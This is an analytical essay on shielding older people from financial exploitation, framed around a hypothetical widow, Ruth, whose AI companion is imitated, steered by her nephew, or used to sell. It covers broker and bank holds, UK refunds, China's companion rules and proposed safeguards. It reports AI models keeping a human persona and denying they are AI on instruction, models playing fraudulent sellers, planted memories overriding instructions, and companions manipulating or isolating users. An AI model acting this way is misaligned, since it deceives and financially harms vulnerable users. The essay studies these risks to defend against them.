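On 13 August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve longer holds, a new kind of delay and a friendlier name for the trusted contact. FINRA (2026) says the changes would let firms intervene quickly while respecting customers' autonomy.

Three more extensions of 30 days each would raise the longest hold under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. Brokers could call the trusted contact an "emergency contact", a term customers may already know from medical forms. Customers could also name one person for all their accounts at a firm. Some now name a contact on one account and overlook the others.

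A new FINRA rule, Rule 2166, would let a broker delay a payment or trade for up to 10 business days if the broker reasonably believed someone was defrauding the customer. It would apply to adults of any age, with or without an impairment. The delay is meant to give the firm time to reach the customer away from the fraudster, explain the scam and persuade them not to go ahead. In January, FINRA had proposed a limit of five days.

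The SEC doesn't appear to have decided on the filing yet. Its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page shows no decision between 15 October and 23 November, and as of 1 December, FINRA's *Notices* announced no change to these rules.

The short delay is based on the idea that fraud depends on urgency. FINRA points to an FBI campaign that urges people to "Take A Beat" before they act, and to research suggesting that strong emotion makes people easier to defraud. A delay works well against a caller who claims to have kidnapped someone's daughter, but a two-week wait alone wouldn't disrupt a scam that uses a companion and never sets a deadline. For Ruth, the main benefit of a delay would be that someone else could talk with her before the money is sent.

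People who hold shares directly with a mutual fund company may have no broker to stop a suspicious withdrawal. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously approved the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on 18 November, after the House had passed it by 414 votes to 2. Fund companies that opt in could hold a suspicious withdrawal for up to 15 business days, and for 10 more if they confirmed exploitation. They would also have to ask customers for a trusted contact. The bill was awaiting the president's signature on 19 November. A nearly identical bill passed the House without opposition in 2023 but did not pass the Senate.

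### The objection to months-long freezes

Chris Iacovella, head of the trade group American Securities Association, wants firms to be able to act on warning signs. But in a March letter about the January version, he objected to making investors who had done nothing wrong endure "months-long freezes, account holds, or intrusive data collection" (quoted in InvestmentNews, *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, 2026).

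FINRA responds that investigators need the time. Brokers' reports of suspected exploitation often go to adult protective services, the state or local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. Their national association told FINRA that financial cases are often the most complex the agencies handle and can take more than a year. Brokers also said that some agencies had not finished investigating, or even replied, when the 55 days ran out.

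FINRA would also allow each new extension only if the broker had followed up with the agency, received no response, and still reasonably believed that exploitation was taking place. At the first extension past day 55, the broker would have to tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account why the hold was continuing and how long it might last. It could leave out anyone it suspected.

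These conditions would keep a broker from forgetting about a frozen payment, but they would do less for an honest customer whose case is waiting for review. An agency's silence isn't evidence of whether Ruth is a victim, yet under the proposal it is one of the grounds for continuing the hold.

There is little evidence on how often long holds are needed. In a 2020 survey of brokers, about 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days. For cases that ran longer, 59% said the average time was between 51 and 100 business days. FINRA concludes that most cases end within the current 55-day maximum but that a significant number don't. The survey relied on firms' reports of their experience and did not track individual holds, so it can't show how many customers would face a 29-week freeze or how many of the frozen payments would turn out to be legitimate.

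FINRA accepts that holds can make customers miss investment opportunities, disrupt urgent payments and feel like an imposition, and that these harms grow the longer a hold lasts. It says it cannot gauge how large they are.

The objection seems strongest when the customer needs the money urgently, such as for a deposit on a place in a care home. It is much weaker in Ruth's case, because she could still use $270,000 and would probably never recover a payment that went to a criminal. A rule based on what customers could still do with the rest of their money would fit these cases better than one based only on the number of days.

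*FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02*, a submission from the securities trade group SIFMA (2026), supports a longer maximum hold. SIFMA was concerned about having to notify every authorised party and any trusted contact when a firm uses the shorter delay in Rule 2166. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, also backs FINRA's general aim, but wants clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief and clearer rules for verifying trusted contacts.

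### Banks, and staff who speak up

FINRA's rules don't apply to ordinary bank accounts, which many older people would use to send $40,000. Many states have passed laws on holds by banks, with different time limits. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2017 that lets a bank hold a suspicious transaction by a vulnerable customer for 10 business days. The bank can extend this by up to 30 business days if an investigating agency asks. In a state without such a law, a bank may have to rely on its contract with the customer and be willing to take the risk of holding the payment.

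Bank employees also worry about breaching a customer's privacy or accusing an innocent relative. The Senior Safe Act, a federal law of 2018, protects certain staff from being sued for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over. To qualify, they must have been trained and must report in good faith and with reasonable care to a suitable body, such as a regulator, the police or adult protective services. The firm is also protected if it has trained the staff who deal with older customers.

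At banks, the Act covers supervisors and compliance or legal staff. A cashier suspicious of Ruth's transfer would normally pass the case to one of them. The Act doesn't require anyone to make a report, and it doesn't give the bank power to stop the payment. If the bank only reports the transfer, the money may leave the account while the agency opens a file.

Brokers have had similar doubts about what they may disclose. According to FINRA's guidance, privacy rules allow a firm to talk to a customer's trusted contact and, in many cases, to warn another financial institution. Such a warning would matter if Ruth lost patience with her broker and tried to send the $40,000 from a savings account at another institution.

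### Britain's shorter delay and its refunds

British banks have less time to stop a payment but a stronger financial reason to try. A bank must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been allowed to wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer is attempting fraud. It may use that time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to make the payment.

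Four days is much shorter than the 55 FINRA allows, and the power doesn't allow a longer delay for older people. Four days would probably give a bank time to reach Ruth and her niece, but an official investigation would take longer.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer. The scheme began with a limit of £85,000 per claim, and Ruth's loss would be well below that. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it share the cost equally. They can deduct an excess of up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning.

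Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies if a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. Ruth's memory loss could well count. If it did, a bank could not refuse her claim on the grounds that she had clicked past a warning, which she had forgotten before she sent the payment.

The scheme would help her most in version A, if the criminal used a British account. In version B, it would depend on whether the nephew had deceived her about who would get the money or what it was for. It would probably not help in version C, because a dispute with a genuine company over a poor product is not a fraud claim. The scheme also excludes international payments and transfers to another account that the customer controls. The second exclusion affects many cryptocurrency victims, who first send money to an exchange account in their own name and lose it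 from there.

Requiring banks to refund victims gives them a reason to look for exploitation even when the law doesn't order them to. An American broker deciding whether to hold Ruth's payment weighs the risk of an angry customer against the risk of a later complaint. A British bank must also consider that it may have to refund the loss. This may lead banks to block more legitimate payments, which makes a fair process for releasing them more important.

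### Do these safeguards work?

*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (2020), by economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi, provides the best evidence on American state laws that enlist financial firms against the exploitation of older people. States adopted these laws at different times, so the economists could compare places that had one with places that didn't yet. They found that exploitation fell after the laws took effect, based on suspected cases that firms had reported to the US Treasury.

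A law that encourages staff to look for exploitation should lead them to report more cases, so a fall in reports suggests that the laws stopped or deterred some thefts. But the data include only the cases that financial firms noticed. If some thieves switched to gift cards or other methods that banks rarely see, the true fall in thefts would be smaller.

Staff training also looks promising. AARP's BankSafe programme teaches bank and credit union employees to recognise and respond to exploitation. In a Virginia Tech evaluation, trained employees reported four times as many suspected cases as untrained ones and saved 16 times as much money.

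The second figure needs more caution than the first. It implies that trained staff saved about four times as much per reported case. Training could have that effect if it helped staff spot the largest thefts, but a few big cases in a modest sample could also produce it. Money that stays in an account on the day of a suspicious request may also leave the following week. The result is a good argument for training cashiers, but the figure of 16 is a poor guide to what another bank should expect.

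Neither study dealt with companion AI or showed how much a trusted contact adds. Frequent contact with friends and family made no clear difference in the postal survey by DeLiema and colleagues, but a trusted contact differs in that the firm calls them about a particular transfer while there is still time to stop it.

### Where a hold fails

A coached customer can avoid a hold by giving a plausible reason for the payment. If Ruth says the $40,000 is for a new roof, the employee may never form the reasonable belief that the rule requires. A companion app controlled by someone else could discourage her from mentioning the app. It could also tell her that the broker only wants to keep earning fees on her savings. She would find this hard to dismiss because the broker does earn those fees. Asking who suggested the payment, and whether that was a person or an app, is more likely to reveal a problem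 than asking whether she is sure.

A coached customer may also wait out the delay. Under the proposed Rule 2166, a firm that fails to persuade the customer within 10 business days would have to release the payment, unless an authority or court extended the delay. Rule 2165 lets Ruth's broker keep delaying the payment against her wishes, but only because she is over 65. A lonely man of 58 with no impairment would get only the short delay under Rule 2166.

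With other payments, the bank can't see who ends up with the money. If Ruth buys gift cards at a supermarket, her bank sees a supermarket purchase. If she opens an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and moves money into it, the bank sees a transfer to an account in her own name. By the time a bank or broker has enough information to question the payment, she may have sent the money where no one can recover it.

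Small payments are harder to spot, although Rule 2165 has no minimum amount and a broker could hold $500 as easily as $40,000. A companion that sold Ruth small extras every few days could take $40,000 in 80 payments of $500, none of which would seem worth a phone call. The payments would look like a habit, and each one that went through would make the next look more normal. A firm would have to look at the total over several months to notice.

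The trusted contact may be the thief. A nephew who helps Ruth with the broker's forms is an obvious choice for the role. FINRA's rule lets a firm leave out a contact it suspects, but at the start of a hold the firm may know only that Ruth trusts him. Verifying his name and telephone number would confirm that he is her nephew, but not that he is honest. After a call from the broker, he could use the companion to prepare her for the next conversation.

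If Ruth had also named her niece, the broker could call the niece first whenever the nephew was anywhere near the payment.

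## How well exploitation can be detected in conversation

Unlike Ruth's broker, her companion's vendor can see her conversations, so its software could look for exploitation before she asks anyone to move money. This would help most in version B, where her nephew is steering the real companion. In version A the criminal uses a copy, so the vendor would see nothing unless Ruth mentioned it to the real companion. In version C the vendor would be checking its own sales pitch. The software might also detect frauds that don't involve the companion, for example if Ruth talks about a new online friend who has offered to invest her savings.

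### Friendly messages, harmful sequence

A fraud that unfolds over weeks is hard to detect because almost every message looks friendly. Someone asks Ruth how she slept, remembers her husband's birthday and mentions an investment that went well. Weeks later, they suggest she not worry her niece about money. A real friend might say any of this, so the harm becomes visible only when someone reads the messages in order.

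Most safety filters check messages one at a time rather than reading the whole conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to software developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days, and experts on this type of fraud reviewed 40% of them. The filters checked every message in the dialogues separately.

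In results published in December 2025, none of the three filters correctly detected the fraud in any dialogue. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%, but always because of a harmless message. For example, one filter classed an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did much better on cruder frauds, flagging 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of online shopping scams. The other two flagged none of those because they were designed mainly to find abusive language.

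The 0.0% is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems, because the dialogues ended before anyone tried to take money. They covered only first contact and the building of trust, so a filter that judges one message at a time was arguably right to let them through. The test shows that such filters offer no protection while a fraudster is winning someone's trust, but not whether they would catch a later request for money.

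### Reading the whole conversation

Software detects conversational scams far better when it takes earlier messages into account. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested several detectors on 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 turns. A detector that assessed each message separately caught about 7% of the frauds, and one that used only the last six messages caught 48%. A third, which kept a running summary of the conversation, caught all 83, typically by the sixth turn.

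That perfect score doesn't measure false alarms, because all 83 conversations were frauds and a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. The fraudsters were also strangers posing as military officers, doctors or celebrities, which can look suspicious very early. Ruth's companion has been affectionate and curious about her life for 14 months because it is designed to be. If a detector treated growing intimacy as a warning sign, it might flag every companion, but it would lose much of its early evidence if it ignored intimacy. None of the detectors described here has been tested on conversations with a companion.

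Adnan and colleagues did measure false alarms on other material. In a mixed set, their detector caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged four of 150 ordinary conversations (2.7%). They then wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin the way scams do, such as a relative asking for help or a bank sending a genuine alert. The detector wrongly flagged five of these (6.6%). Specialised training does not guarantee such low rates. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 60.2% for a model that its developers had trained on synthetic fraud transcripts.

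Even a good detector may not identify the right time to step in. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports and tested whether software could predict when a scammer was about to make the final move, such as asking for payment. On its scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking of the risk scores 100. Four general-purpose models scored between 63 and 70. A simple formula that used only the number of turns so far scored 78, and the best specially trained model scored 83. Counting turns worked because the reconstructed conversations were short and followed a similar course, so it would not help the vendor decide when to step in after 14 months of daily conversation.

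### Asking whether it is a machine

Users can't rely on asking a new friend whether it is a bot, because a single instruction from the bot's operator can stop it from disclosing that it is. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers identified the speaker as an AI.

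In a newer and much larger test, models admitted to being AI more often, but their honesty was just as fragile. For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute collected questions from people in 49 countries and put the direct ones to 17 text models and six speech models. The models had a role to play, such as a customer service agent, but no instruction to hide what they were. Text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Adding a sentence that told the best performers never to say they were AI cut their rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from close to 90%, when it had no role or instruction, to below 5%.

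Newer models have since replaced most of these and may be harder to stop from admitting that they are AI, but a criminal can choose an older one. An admission is still worth believing, but a denial doesn't show that the speaker is human. Many people would never get either answer, since only 31% of the attempts to find out in *RealityTest* asked the question directly. Neither answer would help Ruth, because she needs to know who is controlling her companion.

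### Recognising a risk and acting on it

A companion could also protect Ruth by answering carefully when she raises something risky herself. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard test, for this. It covers 50 types of risk to older people, including scams, unsafe medical advice and pressure over wills. It contains 6,498 labelled prompts and 3,906 labelled responses, and half of each are unsafe. The researchers wrote 500 prompts by hand, but a language model generated most of the rest.

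Ten models each answered 500 of the unsafe prompts. An answer counted as safe only if it acknowledged the risk to an older person and avoided helping with anything harmful. In a separate test, each model classified the prompts as safe or unsafe. The table shows five of the ten models, including the highest and lowest scorers. Newer models have replaced all ten.

| Model | Called the prompt unsafe when asked | Answered safely | Failed both requirements |
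|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | 28.2% |

The scoring is strict enough that an answer could count as unsafe if it steered someone away from a bad investment without mentioning their age, even though many 75-year-olds would prefer that answer. Most of the unsafe answers failed only one of the two requirements, so the last column is a better guide to how often a model was clearly dangerous.

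The gap between the first two columns is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised nearly every risk when asked but answered safely less than half the time, which suggests that some models contain the relevant knowledge but don't use it when answering. Adding a step that analysed the risk first and gave the model guidance raised GPT-5.1's rate of safe answers from 56.2% to 91.7%.

Other tests have found the same gap in fraud. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to advise a renter during 300 simulated conversations about housing. After reading the full transcripts, GPT-4o spotted missing verification in 38 of the 60 cases where it was missing, yet advised the renter to continue in all 60. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) reports a November test in which newer models played fraudulent sellers. The model playing the seller recognised the scenario as a scam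 in 472 of 1,200 conversations, which usually, but not always, stopped the fraud.

How useful a warning is can depend on which model gives it. When Xu and colleagues showed models the conversations one turn at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in during 96.3% of the frauds and 1.7% of the honest conversations. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in more often during honest conversations (31.7%) than during frauds (24.2%).

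### How many alarms would be true

Fan and colleagues also retrained Llama Guard 3 on their own data, which raised its accuracy on prompts from 63.3% to 96.2%. But the test used single prompts much like those in the training data, and about half of the test prompts were unsafe. Exploitation is much rarer among real users, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Leguizamon and colleagues used the financial vulnerability scale from the Health and Retirement Study to classify the highest-scoring third of their 304 participants as high risk. The scale flagged 12 of the 19 people who later reported fraud (63%) and cleared 201 of the 285 who didn't (71%). But it also flagged the other 84 people who reported no fraud, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who later reported fraud, was only 13%. Of those it cleared, 97% reported no fraud, only slightly more than the 94%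 of the whole sample who reported none.

Now suppose a vendor has 10,000 older users and someone is exploiting 50 of them. Its detector is right 96.2% of the time about both groups:

- Of the 50 exploited users, it flags about 48 and misses two.
- Of the other 9,950, it wrongly flags 3.8%, or about 378.
- Of the 426 alarms, 48 are true, which is 11%.

The figure of 50 exploited users is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many companion users are being exploited. If there were 500, 57% of the alarms would be true. The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well on real conversations as it did on the benchmark, which is optimistic. With the error rates that Adnan and colleagues measured, 16% of alarms would be true if users' conversations resembled ordinary chat, but only 7% if they resembled the harmless conversations that open like scams.

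Finally, the calculation assumes that each user is checked only once. A vendor would probably check repeatedly, and false alarms would build up. If it checked weekly and each week's errors were independent, about 87% of users who weren't being exploited would set off at least one false alarm within a year. In practice the errors would probably cluster among certain users, so a widow who often talks about her son's debts might set off the alarm every week while her neighbour never did.

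### What a second check changes

A second check on the 426 flagged users can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table compares three hypothetical second checks. In each case, a user stays flagged only if the second check flags them too.

| Second check | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 378 | 11% |
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 46 | 14 | 76% |
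| Equally accurate, but repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 46 | 196 | 19% |
| Catches 80% and clears 90%, with unrelated errors | 38 | 38 | 50% |

Having another language model read the same conversation would probably give results like those in the third row, since both models could misread the same harmless story. A weaker check that uses different evidence, such as whether the user is about to pay someone new, could do more good, but it would miss more victims. In the last row, about 12 of the 50 exploited users would go unnoticed, compared with two under the first check alone.

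A trained person could also make the second check and would probably catch things that software misses. But they would have to read the private conversations of 378 people who were in no trouble, many of whom confided in a companion because they thought nobody else was listening.

### Matching the response to the signal

An alarm that is right one time in nine is enough to justify a question, such as asking Ruth whether anybody has suggested moving money or keeping it private. For the 378 people who didn't need it, a polite question is a small nuisance if it doesn't come every week. Ruth's answer would also provide new evidence, although a coached user might hide the truth. In version B, the question would have to reach her by a route her nephew doesn't control.

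A short pause is also reasonable after a weak signal if the sum is large. If an alarm has an 11% chance of being right and concerns $40,000, the average loss is about $4,500, which is more than a day's delay usually costs. The companion could stop discussing the investment until the next day but still talk about everything else. It could also suggest that Ruth ring her niece, which leaves the decision with her. Fan and colleagues recommend this kind of step because too many refusals would take away older people's independence.

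The vendor needs much stronger evidence to call a relative without asking Ruth first. If it relied on the first check alone, it would wrongly alarm 378 families, some of whom might try to take over a competent person's finances. A call might also reveal something Ruth had told only her companion. With the best second check in the table, 46 of 60 calls would be justified, which is much easier to defend. Even then, the vendor should not call anyone who manages her companion.

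## Protective defaults for companions used by older people

Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer companion AI in China have had to step in when they find that a user is losing a large sum of money. The companion laws in force in New York and California deal mainly with suicide and children and require nothing similar, so a vendor could obey both and do nothing while Ruth discussed sending $40,000 to a stranger.

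### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its measures in April with four other government bodies. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service bots and work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

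Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Priorities and Compliance Limits for Human-like AI Interaction*, think this covers improper selling and investment advice. If these lawyers are right, version C could break the rules even if Ruth lost only a little, because the Chinese ban, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not require the harm to be significant. Providers must also end a session promptly when the user asks, and may not keep talking to delay them. That would rule out most of the manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

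According to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *Interim Measures for Managing Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026), providers must ask every user for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a provider finds that a user faces or has suffered a major property loss, it must help and promptly call that contact. The measures don't define a major loss. They also make no exception for a contact who may be the thief, so in version B the provider might have to call Ruth's nephew.

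The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December singled out older people much more than the final measures do.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a user's relatives | Ban protects older users | Ban on virtual relatives protects minors only |
| Emergency contact | Minors and older people must give one | Providers must ask all users |
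| Danger to money | Provider notifies an older user's contact | Provider helps any user facing a major loss and notifies the contact |
| Anti-fraud systems | On the list of systems a provider must have | Not on the list |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes and notifies the contact |

Under the draft, Ruth could not have had a companion that talked like her late husband, even if he had agreed to it before he died. The final measures leave that choice to her, but they also let a company sell her one. Only the general ban on manipulation would stop the company from using his voice to recommend an annuity.

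Dropping the human takeover was probably wise. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. A stranger who interrupted to ask about Ruth's savings could similarly alarm her, and she might reasonably suspect that the stranger was the fraudster.

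Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a serious breach, or twice that if the breach harms someone's life or health. A vendor that earned a good commission on sales like the one in version C could treat such a fine as a business expense. The authorities can also order it to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to reach companies based abroad.

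### What American laws give adults

Twelve states have passed laws on companion AI, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly cover disclosure, minors, users in crisis and false claims to offer licensed professional services. Tobey and colleagues don't list financial exploitation among these shared themes.

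*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires companions to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The law does not require anyone to prevent financial harm.

A parallel bill, New York State Legislature's *A. 6767* (2025), came a little closer. It would have required a response when a user expressed "possible financial harm to others" and allowed victims to sue if a violation led to financial harm. Neither provision is in the law that passed. Even this bill would have helped Ruth only if her nephew had told his own companion about his plan.

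California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives adults two main protections. The company must say that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human, and it must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The bill requires reminders every three hours only for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. A man who sent money to a character because its platform had failed to label it as AI might have a claim. Ruth would have no claim in any of the three versions of her case, because she knows her companion is software.

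Oregon and Washington have gone further. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes their laws as a new generation that also covers product design and techniques for keeping users engaged. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that both let individuals sue. Washington's law may matter particularly to older people because the state already pays for ElliQ through Medicaid.

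Singer and Sheehan point out that California relies heavily on lawsuits, while China prescribes what companies must do and checks compliance centrally. Neither approach has a track record at scale. A prescribed safeguard can protect Ruth before her money is gone, and it doesn't depend on her noticing a loss and hiring a lawyer.

### A proposed set of defaults

The nine defaults below are a proposal. No law requires all of them, and nobody has tested whether together they would reduce exploitation. The user could change any of these defaults.

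1. The companion never asks for money and has no means of paying anyone.
2. When the user discusses a large transfer, the companion pauses that subject for a day and the vendor checks by another route.
3. The user chooses a trusted contact, who learns only that there may be a problem with money.
4. The companion never claims to be human.
5. Messages from the companion or its vendor arrive through one channel that the user can verify.
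6. The user can see what the companion remembers and hears about any changed setting.
7. Nobody uses an emotional conversation to sell anything.
8. The companion never encourages the user to keep secrets from other people.
9. If the company closes or changes hands, the user gets notice and the vendor deletes the conversations unless the user wants to keep or transfer them.

No companion appears to combine all nine defaults, but some products already have some of them. Companions covered by the Chinese measures must offer an easy exit and let users copy or delete their conversations. Many general chatbots let users view and edit saved memories. Flourish let people leave without pressure in the farewell audit, and Meela encourages its users to spend time with other people.

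### Payments and pauses

A companion with no connection to Ruth's accounts can't empty them, no matter who controls it. The vendor should leave out the payment function rather than instruct the companion not to pay, because a planted memory might override that instruction.

The rule against asking for money would mainly help against impostors. If Ruth knows that her companion never asks for money, she can tell that a request comes from an impostor. A criminal would respond by telling her that her savings are in danger and that she should move them somewhere safe, so the rule has to cover moving money as well as giving it. The companion could still explain a bill or help her judge whether an offer looks like a fraud. If it refused to discuss money at all, she might take those questions to somebody less trustworthy.

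Ruth would lose some convenience. A companion that can order groceries and pay the gas bill is a real help to someone with poor eyesight. She could switch on payments to a shop she names, up to a monthly limit, but each exception gives a hijacker something to exploit.

The pause would work differently because it delays only the companion's discussion of the payment. Suppose Ruth mentions that she is about to send $40,000. The companion says it will discuss the payment again tomorrow and changes the subject. Meanwhile, the vendor calls a number she chose when she set up the companion and asks whether anyone suggested the payment or told her to keep it secret. Ruth could still go straight to her bank and send the money.

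This borrows from the holds that brokers use and from China's duty to intervene. A break may help because the AI in Akbulut and colleagues' investing experiment changed many people's minds within a single conversation, and some of that effect might fade overnight. Nobody has tested this with a companion.

Most of the interruptions would be false alarms, and Ruth might tire of answering questions about a new roof, so she should set the limit herself. An attacker could keep each payment below the limit or coach her to give a harmless answer. Adding up all the payments she mentions over several months would make small ones harder to hide, but coaching would still work. In version B, the call would also be useless if it went to her nephew's phone.

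### Whom the companion tells, and what it keeps quiet

Ruth's trusted contact should get a short message asking them to ring her about a possible problem with money. The message should not include a transcript or reveal what she has said about her health, her marriage or the contact. The contact could not change her settings or stop her from using the companion.

As with a broker's trusted contact, the thief could get himself named as the contact. Ruth should be able to name two people, at least one of whom doesn't manage her account. If someone asks to change a contact, the vendor should tell the current one and wait a week before making the change. Users with nobody to name might choose a local agency for older people, if one were willing to take such calls, or leave the space blank and rely on the other defaults.

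Ruth's companion should never suggest that she hide something from her family, her bank or her doctor. This rule is meant to counter a common tactic of investment fraudsters, who cut victims off from anyone who might object.

But people also have good reasons for secrecy. A woman whose son takes her pension may need to keep her plans from him, and a companion that urged her to tell her family could put her in danger. The companion should therefore be allowed to respect her own wish for secrecy, but not to ask her to keep a secret. A manipulator could still discourage her from talking to others without mentioning secrecy, for example by having the companion remark every week on how busy her niece seems. That would be much harder for software to detect than a plain instruction not to tell anyone.

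### Knowing who is speaking

The companion should answer honestly whenever someone sincerely asks whether it is human. An honest answer might have kept Thongbue Wongbandue at home. This rule would spoil some role play, but a user who enjoys it could agree in advance that the character stays in role until they sincerely ask. In *RealityTest*, a single instruction was enough to suppress honest answers, so the vendor should use a separate check on what the companion says. These measures would not stop criminals who run their own bots.

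The same honesty should apply to a companion that imitates a dead relative. A default narrower than the ban in China's draft would allow such a companion if the user asked for it and the relative had agreed while alive, but the companion could never discuss money. The widow could then keep the voice without anyone using it to sell her things. This rule would still disappoint some mourners, because many people died before anyone could have asked them.

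Ruth also needs a way to recognise messages from her real companion. The simplest rule would be that the companion talks to her only through the device or app she already uses, and that the vendor never rings her or emails her links. A cryptographic check of the kind Heiding and Lermen recommend could confirm each message in the background, while the device showed a light that other software couldn't control. A printed card beside the device could remind her of the rule.

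Vendors could no longer send emails to bring people back, and a telephone service would have to let Ruth call a saved number instead of calling her. An impostor might claim that the device is broken and that her companion will use a new number for a while, and if Ruth believed that, the light on the real device would not protect her.

A hijacker uses the real companion, so verifying the channel wouldn't expose the hijacker, but a visible memory could. The memory should list each saved fact in plain words, with its date and source, as Dash and colleagues recommend. Ruth might not spot a false entry, so the vendor should notify both her and a trusted contact of important changes, choosing a contact who did not make them. If someone changes how the companion talks about money, it could also tell her so for several days.

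Ruth's nephew could explain the message away or make so many harmless changes that she stops listening. He might also leave the settings alone and send his suggestions through the feature that reads out relatives' messages, so the companion should always name the sender. Being able to delete conversations usually protects users, but if anyone with Ruth's password can do it, her nephew can destroy the evidence. Deletion should take effect after 30 days, with a notice to Ruth and her contact, unless she has an urgent reason to remove something sooner.

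### Selling to an attached user

The investing experiment suggested that an AI with a product to promote can persuade people without guilt trips or false urgency, so the companion should not be given a product to promote.

It is hard to tell when an emotional conversation ends, so the safest default is to treat every conversation with a companion as emotional and never let the companion recommend anything that someone pays the vendor to promote. The vendor could still advertise on its website or include a clearly labelled offer with the bill. Users could turn on recommendations in conversation, but the companion should not be allowed to suggest this.

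This default would cost vendors money, and they would probably pass some of the cost on to users. A free companion supported by advertising might disappear, which would hurt the people least able to pay for a replacement. A vendor could also evade the rule by calling a promotion "information" or by taking the partner's payment under another name. The rule therefore has to cover any promotion a partner pays for, whatever the promotion or payment is called, even if the money goes to a related company.

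Selling the whole company would give the buyer the same opportunity. Ruth should get at least 90 days' notice of a sale, on paper as well as from the companion, and her trusted contact should be notified too. The buyer should receive her conversations only if she agrees. China already requires notice when a service closes and consent before a provider gives conversations to a third party, but its measures set no notice period and don't specify whether a buyer counts as a third party.

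Automatic deletion could be cruel if Ruth lost 14 months of shared history because she forgot to reply. The vendor could give her a private copy and keep a sealed one for a year in case she or a court needed it, though a thief could still steal the sealed copy. Criminals would probably also send fake closure notices that offer to save a companion for a fee, so a real notice should contain no link and never ask for payment.

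### Ruth's case with the defaults on

The table shows how the nine defaults would work in the three versions of Ruth's case if the vendor has built them properly.

| Default | A: a criminal imitates the companion | B: her nephew steers the companion | C: the vendor promotes a partner's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests or payments | Exposes him if she remembers the rule | Blocks direct theft, but he can still persuade her | Blocks a request, but a recommendation could get around it |
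| Pause and second channel | Fails unless she tells the real companion | Helps if he can't answer the call | Helps only if the vendor checks its own sale |
| Trusted contact | Fails unless the real companion or her bank raises the alarm | Fails if he is the only contact | Weak, because the contact finds a genuine company |
| Never claims to be human | Fails, because she expects an AI | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
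| One verifiable channel | Main protection | Fails, because the channel is genuine | Fails, because the channel is genuine |
| Visible memory and settings | Fails | Main protection | Fails if the vendor hides its own instructions |
| No selling | Fails, because he ignores it | Fails, because he isn't the seller | Main protection |
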